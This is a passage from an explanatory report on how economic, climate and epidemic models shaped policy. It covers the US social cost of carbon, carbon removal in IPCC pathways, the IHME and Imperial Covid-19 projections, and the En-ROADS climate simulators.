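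| 2013, corrected 2015 | Obama | $36 (emissions in 2015, 2007 dollars) | 3% | The world's |
| 2017–2019 | Trump | $1 and $8 (2016 dollars) | 7% and 3% | The United States' |
| 2021 | Biden | $51 (emissions in 2020, 2020 dollars) | 3% | The world's |
| 2023 | Biden | $190 (emissions in 2020, 2020 dollars) | 2% | The world's |
| 2025 | Trump | None | None | None |

The price rose in 2013 because the working group switched to newer versions of DICE, FUND and PAGE, which included changes such as a revised treatment of sea-level rise. Its *Technical Update of the Social Cost of Carbon for Regulatory Impact Analysis*, corrected in 2015, kept the same discount rates. The new price first appeared in a rule on the standby power of microwave ovens.

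In 2017 President Donald Trump disbanded the working group and told agencies to follow the budget office's 2003 guidance, which set default discount rates of 3% and 7% and a focus on domestic effects. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) recounts that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then used similar models and got estimates from $1 to $8. Counting only American damage cut the price by roughly six-sevenths at the same 3% rate, and moving from 3% to 7% cut the remainder by seven-eighths.

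People disagree about whether the United States should count damage abroad in its price of carbon, and climate science cannot settle the question. Those who want a global figure argue that harm abroad also affects Americans, and that other countries may cut their emissions if the United States does. Opponents doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate, and say that American rules should serve Americans.

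Joe Biden restored the working group and its global figures, adjusted for inflation. In 2023 the budget office lowered its discount rate for long-term effects to 2%, and EPA published new estimates that drew on advice from the National Academies and replaced the three old models. Figures from the Congressional Research Service help separate the causes of the increase. For a tonne emitted in 2030, at a discount rate of 2.5%, the official price was $50 in the 2010 estimates (about $61 in 2020 dollars), $89 in those from 2021 and $140 in those from 2023. Changes to the models and data therefore more than doubled the price with the discount rate fixed, though EPA's newer rates also declined slowly over time. Lowering the rate in the 2023 estimates from 2.5% to 1.5% raised the price from $140 to $380.

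Trump disbanded the group again on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That May, Jeffrey Clark, acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies that the government would no longer keep a uniform estimate. The cases in which they would need to price emissions would be "few to none", he wrote in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025). Under the memo, agencies legally required to consider greenhouse gases should do the minimum and count only domestic effects, unless a law requires more. If a court makes them measure emissions, they should still not put a dollar value on them. If an appeals court did require a dollar value, Clark told agencies to ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to follow a court's ruling in other cases. The memo ended the $190 figure reported in *White House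 bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025).

The EPA soon followed the instructions. In *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (2025), Chemnick reported that the agency's proposal to repeal power plant limits put no price on the climate damage. In February 2026 the agency repealed its endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare, along with the vehicle standards that rested on it. It argued mainly that the part of the Clean Air Act used for the finding gives it no power to regulate vehicles to protect the climate. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*). In September 2026 the agency also repealed most of the power plant limits, effective 16 November. It estimated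 savings of up to $310 billion in a fact sheet (EPA, 2026), but a present value of $160 billion in the rule itself, according to GAO's *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*. The campaign group NRDC is suing over that repeal too (Hankins, Doniger and Levin, *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, 2026).

In late 2026 the social cost of carbon has no official federal value, though no act of Congress forbids one and a later president could restore it. Some states are still interested. For example, *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (Pope, 2026) reports that the Virginia governor's new energy plan includes language about it. The larger federal dispute is now over whether the EPA may regulate greenhouse gases at all, and if it may not, the value assigned to a tonne hardly matters. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, called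 the repeal of the endangerment finding "the main event" in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026).

### Whether the price changed any rules

Presidents chose some of the parameters to suit their policies. No discovery about the climate or markets in 2017 explains why the price fell to $8 or less, and the new discount rates and scope both lowered it, as the administration wanted. The lower rate adopted in 2023 also suited the president, but it was better supported, because the real return on long-term government bonds had averaged about 2% over the previous thirty years.

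It is harder to tell whether the price changed any decisions. The Congressional Research Service says that the low estimates "played a role" in rules that repealed or revised earlier ones. But in *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?* (2015), Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz reviewed the major federal regulations since 2008 and found that including the price generally did not change which option ranked best. Fuel savings or reductions in other pollution were enough to justify many of these rules.

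The vehicle standards allow a rough test of both views. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding and Repeal* (2026), the EPA estimated in 2024 that its standards would prevent 8.2 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055 and bring net benefits of about $2.3 trillion. In 2026 it estimated that repealing them would add 8.3 billion tonnes and bring anything from a net cost of $180 billion to a net benefit of $920 billion, depending on fuel prices and how many years of fuel costs it counted.

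At $190 a tonne, the emissions in the 2024 analysis come to about $1.6 trillion. That is less than the standards' total net benefit, so they would have passed a cost-benefit test even with a carbon price of zero. The result for the repeal depends more on the price, because its best case, a benefit of $920 billion, disappears above about $111 a tonne. At the first Trump administration's $8, the extra emissions would have cost only $66 billion, leaving most of that benefit. This arithmetic ignores inflation and the timing of the emissions, but it suggests that the choice between $8 and $190 could decide whether the repeal looked worthwhile. The EPA probably would have gone ahead at either price, because it justified the repeal on legal grounds.

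### Pindyck's charge

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, made the best-known attack on the models in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013). He answered the title's question with "very little". He had three complaints. The discount rate has a huge effect on the carbon price the models produce, and economists do not agree on it. The damage functions are "completely ad hoc", with no theory or data behind them for high temperatures. And the models give no information about the possibility of a catastrophe, which he considered the main reason to act. He thought that using a computer model hid this ignorance and gave the results a precision that was "illusory and misleading".

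Pindyck still favoured a carbon tax, and compared climate policy to insurance. He later asked experts how likely a very large loss of output was, and how much cutting emissions would reduce that chance. Using only the responses of the most confident experts, and dropping extreme answers, he got a carbon price of $80 to $100 a tonne.

Economists who defend the models mostly admit their weaknesses. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, who had both worked in the Obama administration, argued in 2017 that agencies need some number because they have to weigh carbon against other costs, and that the sensible response to weak models is to improve them. John Weyant of Stanford argued the same year that the models are most useful for showing how the parts of the problem fit together. Another reply is that expert opinion also rests on models, but unstated ones that nobody can check. When Nordhaus ran Stern's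 parameters through DICE, everyone could see which parameters caused the disagreement, whereas a survey of experts would have shown only that they disagreed.

Research since 2013 has partly answered the complaint about damage. Kevin Rennert and colleagues (2022), whose model was one of three sources for EPA's $190, built their damage estimates from studies of deaths in hot and cold weather, crop yields, energy use and rising seas. Deaths and farming, in about equal parts, made up nearly all of their estimate of $185 a tonne. These studies are far better evidence than a curve through a few points, but they draw mostly on warming and weather that people have already experienced, so they do little to answer the complaint about catastrophe.

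Pindyck's critics are right that models like DICE are useful for finding out which assumptions matter. But Pindyck is right to criticize the single number, because DICE cannot estimate the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide to within even a factor of five. Anyone who saw the official $21 figure without reading the rest of the document could not have known how uncertain it was.

Clark's memo makes an argument a little like Pindyck's. It lists the uncertainties, including discount rates and future growth, and concludes that dollar estimates would "simply mislead the American public". But leaving the damage out of an analysis has the same effect on the total as setting the price at zero, which is itself a precise number, and one that hardly any economist defends. The EPA also published totals that depended on oil prices decades ahead. In Friedman's report on the memo, Michael Greenstone, a Chicago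 economist who had helped to create the official price, complained that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. His complaint is fair about the decision to drop the price, though the choice of discount rate was never simply a matter of fact.

### Carbon removal in the IPCC's pathways

Under the best policy in the 2016 version of DICE, the planet warmed by about 3.5°C by 2100. Governments had agreed in Paris in 2015 to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. They didn't get these targets from DICE, and they relied on another kind of integrated assessment model to find out how to meet them.

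These models, which include IMAGE and MESSAGE, describe power stations, fuels, farms and forests in far more detail. Most emission pathways built with them include no damage function. Instead, the modeler sets a limit on warming, usually as a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit, and the computer finds the cheapest way to stay within it. The IPCC collects hundreds of these pathways from research teams and assesses them.

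By the mid-2000s, emissions had risen so far that modelers could hardly find any route to the lowest targets. Some teams then added the option of growing plants, burning them for energy, and capturing and burying the carbon dioxide. This process, called bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), removes more carbon dioxide than it emits, because the plants take carbon from the air and the burial keeps it out. BECCS made the low targets reachable in the models, and it was part of RCP2.6, the low counterpart of the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5. *Betting on negative emissions* (Fuss et al., 2014) found that of the 116 pathways in the IPCC's then-latest assessment that were likely to keep warming below 2°C, 101 used BECCS. The IPCC's 2018 special report found that every pathway that kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot removed between 100 and 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon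 dioxide this century, equal to roughly 2.5 to 25 years of emissions at the current rate.

Discounting explains much of why the models use so much removal, and use it so late. Suppose that cutting a tonne today costs $50 and removing one in 55 years will cost $300. At 5%, a typical rate in these models, the future $300 is worth about $20 today, so it is cheaper to emit now and remove later. At 2% it is worth $101, so it is cheaper to cut now. Using a full model, Johannes Emmerling and colleagues (2019) found that lowering the rate from 5% to 2% more than doubled the model's present-day carbon price and reduced the overshoot of the emissions budget by more than half.

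The World3 team refused to count on any technology that was not yet feasible, but the teams behind the IPCC pathways relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which had hardly left the pilot stage. Cassen and Cointe note that scepticism about these "negative emissions" has revived arguments much like those over *The Limits to Growth*, and that critics describe the modelers as "corridor-makers" who narrow the futures that politicians consider.

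In *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016), Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called reliance on carbon removal an unjust, high-stakes gamble, because if it fails, the people who suffer will not be those who chose to rely on it. Oliver Geden, a German policy researcher, argued in 2015 that the pathways let politicians keep saying 2°C was within reach while emissions rose. Each year of delay should have made the target look less plausible, but modelers could assume more removal and report that the target was still feasible.

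This account is plausible and the timing fits, but it is much harder to show that the pathways kept people believing in the targets. Small island states had campaigned for 1.5°C for years for reasons unrelated to models, and diplomats rarely abandon a target they have just agreed on. Nobody has compared governments that saw pathways with removal to governments that saw pathways without it.

Modelers reply that governments asked them how to meet the targets, and that the pathways only show what meeting a target would take. If that includes an absurd amount of carbon removal, they argue, readers should doubt that the target can be met. Modelers have also tried to reduce the dependence on removal. In 2018 Arnulf Grubler and colleagues published a pathway that keeps warming to 1.5°C without BECCS by cutting the world's energy use by about 40% by 2050. In 2019 Joeri Rogelj and colleagues proposed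 building pathways around the peak temperature and the date at which emissions reach zero, so that a pathway cannot emit too much early on and leave later generations to remove the excess.

The first reply is correct about the models, but it depends on readers noticing the condition. A minister told that 1.5°C is "still feasible" is not told how many billion tonnes of carbon dioxide must be buried in the 2080s. Grubler's pathway is a better answer because it shows that removal on a huge scale was a choice that was cheap in the models, and that people can compare it with other choices.

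The target now depends on removal for a simpler reason, which is that a temporary breach of 1.5°C is "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 23 October 2026*. November was the first month on record at 2°C above pre-industrial levels, according to Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 4 December 2026*, though a single month during a strong El Niño does not break the Paris limit. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimates that the long-term average could reach 2°C between 2043 and 2047, but warns that this is a simple extrapolation of past trends.

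Once warming has passed 1.5°C, lowering it by a tenth of a degree would require removing about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, by the same IPCC estimate of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. A 2024 assessment of the industry estimated that people now remove about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests. BECCS and the other new methods account for only about a thousandth of the total.

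## Projections read as forecasts: pandemic models and dashboards

Climate-economy models took decades to become official tools, but in March 2020 epidemic models reached heads of government within days. Two mattered most in Britain and the United States. Imperial College London's Report 9 simulated the new coronavirus spreading from person to person and projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to stop it. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington fitted a curve to reported deaths and put the result on a public dashboard, which in April projected about 60,000 American deaths.

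One American figure is 37 times the other, but they don't contradict each other, because the first assumes no response and the second assumes strict measures in every state. Many people read both as forecasts and concluded that the modelers didn't know what they were doing.

### Report 9 and the epidemic nobody expected

In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted a simulation they had built to plan for pandemic flu. The simulation fills a virtual country with people and uses census data to assign them to households, schools and workplaces. Infected people pass the virus to some of those they meet, with about a third of infections happening at home, a third at school or work, and a third elsewhere. The most important parameter is R0, the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. The team set it at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic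 in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6.

Multiplying three numbers nearly reproduces the famous total of 510,000 deaths. In the model, 81% of the population catches the virus and 0.9% of those infected die, which comes to about 470,000 deaths in a population of 65 million. The team's 95% range for the share of infected people who die was 0.4% to 1.4%, which implies a toll of about 230,000 to 790,000, but the headline figure appeared without a range.

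In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), Wood, Wit and colleagues criticise the British epidemic models for leaving out most of the variation between individuals. This matters because people with many contacts tend to catch a virus first, and once they are immune it spreads more slowly. In the simplest textbook model, an R0 of 2.4 means 88% of people are eventually infected. If half the population has three times as many contacts as the other half, the same R0 gives 72%. Report 9 included some variation, such as age and how infectious each person is. Including more variation would probably have lowered its projected death toll, but by much less than the uncertainty about how many infected people die.

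Ferguson and colleagues called it "unlikely" that there would be no measures or changes in behaviour, and said people would probably act without being told to. But they introduced the totals with "we would predict", a phrase people usually use for things they expect to happen.

The report was meant to compare policies. The best version of "mitigation" isolated the sick, quarantined their households and kept the over-70s away from other people for about three months. It halved projected deaths, to about 250,000 in Britain, but still needed at least eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide. "Suppression" added school closures and distancing for the whole population, both switched on and off according to the number of new intensive-care cases. At an R0 of 2.4, it led to between 8,700 and 51,000 projected deaths over two years, depending on the thresholds for switching,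 with distancing in force about three-quarters of the time.

These results depended on guesses about compliance, such as the team's assumption that half of households would comply with quarantine. Behavioural scientists might have helped, but Graham Medley, who co-chaired the government's modelling group, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the group's links with its behavioural counterpart were "non-existent initially" (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*).

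### Why the IHME curve fell as fast as it rose

IHME built its model because its university's hospitals wanted to know how many beds and ventilators they would need. IHME thought reported deaths were a better guide than reported cases because so few people could get tested.

First, IHME took each state's deaths per head, adjusted for age, from the day they passed 0.31 per million. Next, it assumed that total deaths would follow an S-shaped curve called the Gaussian error function, which makes daily deaths follow a bell curve:

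daily deaths on day t = deaths on the peak day × e^(−α² × (t − β)²)

Here β is the day of the peak, and α sets how steep the curve is. Third, it estimated when deaths would peak in each state, based on places where they had already peaked and how soon those places had imposed distancing. In March the only such place was Wuhan, but by mid-April there were 13, in China, Italy, Spain and the United States. Finally, it fitted the curve to each state's deaths so far and added up the results.

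The symmetry comes from the square in the formula. Ten days before the peak and ten days after it, (t − β)² is 100, so the model gives the same number of deaths on both days. Suppose a state's daily deaths rise from 6 to 50 to a peak of 100 over twenty days. The curve must then fall to 50 and back to 6 over the next twenty, for a total of about 2,100 deaths, half of them by the peak.

An epidemic does not have to fall as fast as it rose. Its speed in each phase depends on how many people each case infects, and that number changes when measures take effect. With Report 9's figures of 2.4 new infections per case and 6.5 days between one infection and the next, cases double about every five days. To make them fall equally fast, measures would have to cut the number of new infections per case to about 0.42. If they only cut it to 0.9, the daily toll takes about six weeks to halve, and about 7,100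 people die in the example state instead of 2,100.

Wuhan's strict lockdown brought a steep fall in deaths. By fitting American deaths to Wuhan's curve, IHME in effect assumed that American measures would work about as well. It also assumed that states without strict measures would adopt them within a week (three weeks in a later version) and that every state would keep them in place. The first version counted a day with three of the four kinds of closure the same as a day with all four.

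Users could not switch these assumptions off, because the model did not represent infected or immune people and so could not calculate what would happen without distancing. It also could not project a second wave, because its curve had a single peak. A Johns Hopkins review of IHME's first paper, *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, pointed out that the approach could not capture slow declines or resurgences. Theo Vos, an IHME professor, told Quartz in April 2020 that people should watch for a longer tail of cases than the curve would predict. By then IHME was combining 13 overlapping bell curves for states with enough data, which allowed a flatter peak, but projected deaths still had to fall soon afterwards.

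### A 95% range that missed two-thirds of the time

IHME published a 95% prediction interval for each state's deaths on each day. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) tested these intervals in *Learning as We Go* by comparing IHME's one-day-ahead predictions for 30 March to 2 April with the deaths that Johns Hopkins University recorded. If the intervals were accurate, about 5% of states should have fallen outside them each day. The actual shares were 73%, 67%, 76% and 51%.

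The errors also changed direction. On 30 March nearly half of the states had deaths below their predicted range, and a day later about half had deaths above it. Reporting delays may partly explain this, because 30 March was a Monday and offices record fewer deaths at weekends. But a range for the next day's reported deaths has to allow for those delays.

Coverage improved in April, and on most days after the first week 82% to 100% of states were inside their ranges. Marchant and colleagues found that the predictions had not become more accurate and that IHME had mostly made the ranges much wider. They doubted that such wide ranges were useful for policy. This seems a little harsh, since a wide range at least shows officials how little the modelers know. IHME revised the model again in early May, and the ranges narrowed. On 4 May only 23% of states were inside them.

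Ranges can also be far too narrow when they leave out a source of uncertainty. IHME's second paper, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), put Europe's peak need for intensive care at 32,291 beds, with a 95% range of 32,157 to 32,425, a width of less than 1% of the estimate. IHME had calculated the beds from deaths, using the same typical lengths of stay for every country, and the range did not account for error in those lengths.

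### From 81,000 deaths to 60,000 to 134,000

The national projections changed a lot within six weeks. The first comes from an IHME press release, *New COVID-19 forecasts* (2020), and the second from a STAT article that KQED republished as *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*. All the projections run to late July or early August.

| Published in 2020 | Projected US deaths | 95% range |
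|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,000 | 38,000 to 162,000 |
| Mid-April | 68,000 | 30,000 to 176,000 |
| Late April | 60,000 | 34,000 to 140,000 |
| 4 May | 134,000 | 95,000 to 242,000 |

The dashboard had also shown about 60,000 in the second week of April. The official toll was already above 68,000 when IHME announced the last of these figures. It passed 100,000 before the end of May and reached about 150,000 by the end of July, above the top of the late April range.

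IHME attributed the changes in its projections to people's behavior. When the projection dropped in early April, IHME's director, Christopher Murray, said that distancing had been a great success, and when it doubled in May, he said that states were reopening and people were going out more. In *Giving Models and Modelers a Bad Name* (2020), Ruth Etzioni, who models cancer at the Fred Hutchinson center in Seattle, rejected much of this explanation. She noted that IHME had also rebuilt the model for the May update and changed the shape of the curve so that deaths fell more slowly. In Washington State, policy and travel had hardly changed during April, yet the model no longer showed that the state could safely reopen on 28 May.

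The early drop is even harder to explain by good behaviour, because the projection had assumed full distancing from the start. Distancing could lower the projection only by working better than it had in Wuhan. *New IHME COVID-19 Forecasts Find Lower Hospital Bed Need* (Caldwell Journal, 2020), an article in a North Carolina newspaper, reproduces the dashboard's figures for the state. Projected deaths fell from 1,534 to 496 on 5 April, then rose to 522 on 8 April. All three figures appear under the heading "COVID-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020", so the projected toll fell by two-thirds under the same assumption.

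### Schroeder's defence

The best defence of IHME is Andrew Schroeder's *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021), which argues that critics mistook a conditional projection for a forecast. Schroeder, a philosopher and former visiting fellow at IHME, reads the early April version of the model as a projection of what would happen if the whole country kept up strict distancing until the end of May. The country did not, so the actual death toll cannot show that the projection was wrong. If the projection was right, weak distancing caused about 47,000 deaths, the difference between the 107,000 people who had died by the end of May and the projected 60,000. In Schroeder's view, the public should have taken 60,000 as the best case, which is a much grimmer message than the one people took from it.

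Schroeder also explains why a governor should want a projection rather than a forecast. A forecast of deaths in California has to include a guess about what California's governor will do, so it doesn't help the governor decide. Hospitals do need forecasts, because they have to buy ventilators for the patients who will actually arrive. In Seattle the difference between the two hardly mattered, because the city had imposed strict measures early and the projection's condition was more or less true there.

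This explains well how people should have read the dashboard, but not what IHME thought it was doing. Schroeder concedes that Murray told critics, "We were willing to make a forecast", and that he was surprised when most states did not impose the measures the model assumed. The press release of 26 March has "forecasts" in its headline and mentions the distancing condition only below it. The second paper, by a group that called itself a forecasting team, says that hospital planners need "forecasts of the most likely trajectory" and offers to supply them. Under the IPCC's rule, a projection becomes a prediction when it is called "most likely", so IHME was making predictions.

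Schroeder relies partly on the claim that IHME never argued that all states would adopt strict measures, as a forecaster would need to. But in March IHME did give a reason for assuming that the remaining states would adopt them within a week: nearly all states were already adopting such measures quickly. The argument was short and turned out to be wrong, but it suggests that IHME expected the remaining states to act.

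The defence also doesn't explain some of the errors. People who died on 31 March had mostly caught the virus weeks earlier, so nothing a governor did on 30 March could have changed the number of deaths the next day. The next-day predictions that Marchant and colleagues tested were therefore forecasts, despite the heading. The reopenings that began in some states in late April cannot have caused many of the 68,000 deaths by 4 May. Nearly half of those deaths were in New York and New Jersey, which had both ordered people to stay at home in March. The condition was close to true in those two states, and deaths there still fell much more slowly than the bell curve allowed.

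IHME presented its numbers as a forecast in press statements and as a conditional projection in the dashboard's heading, and they were too low on either reading. Schroeder divides the blame between IHME and its readers, noting that the condition was in the heading. That is a fair point, but the dashboard showed only one scenario, so visitors had nothing to compare it with and could easily stop noticing a condition that never changed.

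### The White House and the dashboard

On 16 March 2020, President Trump announced 15 days of distancing guidelines. On 29 March, three days after IHME published its first projections, he extended them to 30 April. Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus task force coordinator, cited the IHME model at that day's briefing and showed it to the press on 31 March. The University of Washington's *Tracking a global hurricane* credits the 31 March presentation with influencing the decision to keep states closed for longer, but Trump had announced the extension two days before. According to Quartz, officials named the model as one of several factors in the decision.

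Birx also said that IHME's figures closely matched the government's own. If so, the task force would probably have given the same advice without IHME, and the model mainly gave that advice public, independent support and a clear chart. Officials may still have been more confident because the two sets of figures agreed, but that is a smaller effect than the university suggests.

Trump used the Imperial figure as a standard for judging the response. On 29 March he said that 2.2 million people could have died if the country had done nothing, and that a toll between 100,000 and 200,000 would mean everyone had done a very good job. Imperial had called the 2.2 million projection unlikely, and almost any outcome would look good beside it. Etzioni had a similar worry about IHME's projections, telling STAT that people would take the falling numbers as proof that the government had prevented a catastrophe,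 when the early ones had been shaky.

The lower figures also strengthened the argument for relaxing restrictions. In Etzioni's account, the drop to 60,000 led to protests that the country had overreacted, which put pressure on officials. STAT reported in mid-April that the model was influencing White House thinking about when to reopen, but did not identify a decision that depended on it. Schroeder describes a clearer case, in which the White House cited IHME's projection when it asked the public for another 30 days of distancing but recommended much less than the projection assumed. He rightly calls this a misuse of the model, since IHME had made no projection for weaker measures.

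The best evidence that the model affected decisions comes from the hospitals it was built for. IHME's second paper reports that the projections made the need for more capacity obvious to the university's hospitals, and that their responses included suspending non-urgent surgery and rearranging wards. This is IHME's own account, and hospitals elsewhere were taking the same steps that month. Still, the staff had asked for projections of their own bed needs before they acted.

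### Covid Act Now and the counties

Covid Act Now gave projections to local officials, who often had no modelers to ask. An Alaska state legislator and volunteers from the technology industry launched the website on 20 March 2020. It ran a simple transmission model for each state and charted the number of people needing hospital care under several policies, from no action to a lockdown like Wuhan's. A line marked the available beds, so visitors could quickly see when the model projected that hospitals would overflow.

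Two days after the launch, Clay Jenkins, the chief elected official of Dallas County, Texas, used the site's projections to explain a stay-at-home order. The site had been built for officials like him. It came closer than IHME's dashboard to what Schroeder says they need, because it showed the results of different choices side by side. But the differences between the curves came from the builders' assumptions about how well each policy would work, and nobody had yet been able to measure those effects in an American county.

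The "no action" curve was also out of date by the time Jenkins used it. Texas had closed its schools, bars and restaurant dining rooms on 19 March, so the choice in Dallas was between those closures and a stricter order. Comparing the stricter order with no action made the order look more effective than it could be.

It is difficult to say whether the site changed the decision. California had ordered its whole population to stay at home on 19 March, and many counties and states did the same within days, some using Covid Act Now and some not. Jenkins may well have issued the order anyway, and the chart was a convenient way to defend it. A single order can't show whether the chart influenced the decision or only helped to defend it, but a comparison of similar counties whose officials did and didn't use the site might. The site later moved away from such projections and became better known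 for measures of the current situation, such as new cases and the share of tests that came back positive.

### London, March 2020

On 2 March, two weeks before Report 9 came out, the British government's modelling group warned of more than 500,000 deaths, according to Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists*. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, belonged to that group. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023) has separate sections on Imperial's modelling of interventions before 5 March, between 5 and 15 March, and for the report itself. Ministers therefore had access to the estimate for two weeks and kept to their plan to slow the virus down, so the usual story that Report 9 shocked the government into a lockdown is too simple.

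Report 9 explains that the team had concluded only "in the last few days" that mitigation would not work in Britain. New data from Italy and British hospitals had doubled a less famous parameter, the estimated need for intensive care, and the health service had become clearer about how many beds it could add. The team now expected even the best version of the existing plan to overwhelm hospitals many times over. The total number of deaths in an uncontrolled epidemic hardly mattered to this argument.

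By 13 March it was clear there were several times more cases than officials had thought, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* (2025). On 16 March the government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, considered slides drawn from Report 9. The government later published the slides as Imperial College and Cambridge University's *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID19) intervention strategies* (2020). Also on 16 March, the government told people to avoid social contact and Imperial released the full report. A compulsory lockdown followed on 23 March.

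Imperial's modelling probably contributed to the change of plan, along with the case counts and what was visibly happening in Italy. The report's publication came too late to influence the advice of 16 March, but it gave the public a reason for that advice. Newspapers cited the figure of 510,000 deaths as the reason, although the advisers had been more worried about hospital beds.

Critics have since attacked the 510,000 as a wild exaggeration. Nobody can check it, because it assumed Britain would do nothing about the epidemic, and Britain did act. Some critics attacked the computer code instead, and Imperial released it. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the files for reproducing the results tables and a certificate from an outside check. These settle whether the program gives the published numbers, but not whether people would obey a quarantine.

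The report's lower numbers are easier to test, and they were too low. The Inquiry's figures imply about 48,000 deaths in England alone by 1 July 2020. Report 9's highest toll for the full set of suppression measures, the closest to what Britain did, was 51,000 for all of Great Britain over two years, and most of its figures for those measures were far lower. The main reason is probably that the virus had already spread much further by late March than the team thought.

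### The Inquiry's own conditional projection

The Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded that SAGE had given high-quality advice very quickly, and that the government had limited the value of the advice by not stating clearly what it wanted to achieve. It rejected the claim that the lockdown had been a mistake and said that it should have come a week earlier. It added that modelling showed this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave.

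The estimate was a conditional projection about the past, and its conditions were lost much as IHME's were. In February 2026 the statistics regulator wrote to the Inquiry about the report's executive summary, which stated that modelling "has established" the reduction. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* objected that this wording overstated the certainty and found that the summary had described the wrong scenario. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. Moving only the lockdown, as the summary described, would presumably have saved fewer lives.

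Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He accepted that "established" was too definitive, but pointed out that the 800-page report uses "estimated" and "could have". He also noted that the academic paper behind the figure had not made the scenario clear. The Inquiry kept its conclusion about the timing of the lockdown, which it said came from all the evidence and not from one model, and introduced stronger checks on the statistics in its summaries.

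## Hands-on use: experiments and surveys with climate simulators

C-ROADS and En-ROADS, two free climate simulators, let users decide what the world does about its emissions and see the new temperature curve within about a second, whereas IHME's dashboard showed a single scenario that visitors could not change. Climate Interactive, an American non-profit, built the simulators with MIT's Sloan School of Management and the modelling firm Ventana Systems. Both use system dynamics, the method Forrester developed at Sloan. According to MIT Sloan's *Interactive simulation motivates climate action at the top* (2026), nearly 500,000 people have used them, including about 25,000 leaders from government, business and other organisations.

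### What the sliders do

C-ROADS models emissions but not the policies that might cut them. For each country or bloc, users enter the year emissions stop growing, the year they start to fall, and how fast they fall. Users also set how much effort goes into protecting and planting forests. The program then shows global emissions and temperature to 2100, along with effects such as sea-level rise.

A main lesson of climate simulators is that carbon dioxide builds up in the air even when emissions stop rising. People emit about 40 billion tonnes a year, and plants and oceans absorb roughly half of it. If every country froze its emissions at today's level, the amount in the air would still grow by about 20 billion tonnes a year, like a bath filling from a tap that runs faster than the drain. Many educated adults wrongly expect the amount in the air to level off when emissions do.

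En-ROADS has nearly 30 sliders and treats the world as one region. Users can tax or subsidise particular fuels, set a carbon price for the whole economy, make buildings and vehicles more efficient, plant trees, or assume a breakthrough in zero-carbon energy. The model builds on an equation called the Kaya identity:

emissions = population × output per person × energy per unit of output × carbon per unit of energy

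Because the four terms multiply, the effect of one slider depends on where the others are. If emissions are 40 billion tonnes, using a fifth less energy cuts them by 8 billion. But if the user has already halved the carbon in each unit of energy, the same reduction in energy use cuts only 4 billion. A policy can therefore look strong or weak depending on the order in which the user moves the sliders.

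According to *The Climate Action Simulation* (Rooney-Varga, Kapmeier and colleagues, 2020), a coal plant in En-ROADS takes an average of six years to build and runs for 30, unless a policy forces it to close early or makes it more expensive to run. This is one reason a new energy source takes decades to make much difference in the model. The limits of the sliders also matter, because a policy will look weak if its slider stops at a low setting. Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Simulator Science* explains that the developers took the default values and limits from a review of published research, and that users can change many of them in a separate "Assumptions" view.

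### Eight minutes at the University of Hagen

Psychologists at the University of Hagen, a German distance-learning university, tested En-ROADS in a randomised experiment without a workshop. They analysed answers from 249 students, who were 32 years old on average and took part for course credit. About three-quarters were women.

The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. Three groups had eight minutes to use En-ROADS to find a set of policies that would limit warming to 1.5°C by 2100. One of them explored the simulator freely, another explored it with extra information about the settings, and the third followed step-by-step advice. The researchers varied the guidance partly because people often study a web simulation without moving its controls. The control group spent eight minutes studying two screenshots, one of the default settings and one of a solution that met the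 target.

Afterwards, everyone rated how strongly nine factors could affect climate change. En-ROADS users gave higher ratings than the control group to carbon pricing, a zero-carbon energy breakthrough, and economic and population growth. They gave lower ratings to fossil fuel taxes, renewable energy subsidies, and energy efficiency, both in transport and in buildings and industry. Ratings of deforestation and tree planting did not differ clearly between the groups.

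After using En-ROADS, students thought better of carbon prices and worse of fuel taxes, although a carbon price works largely as a tax on fossil fuels. The simulator has separate sliders for the two, and a tax on one fuel does less than a carbon price that covers all of them. The change in students' views may partly reflect how the developers divided up the policies.

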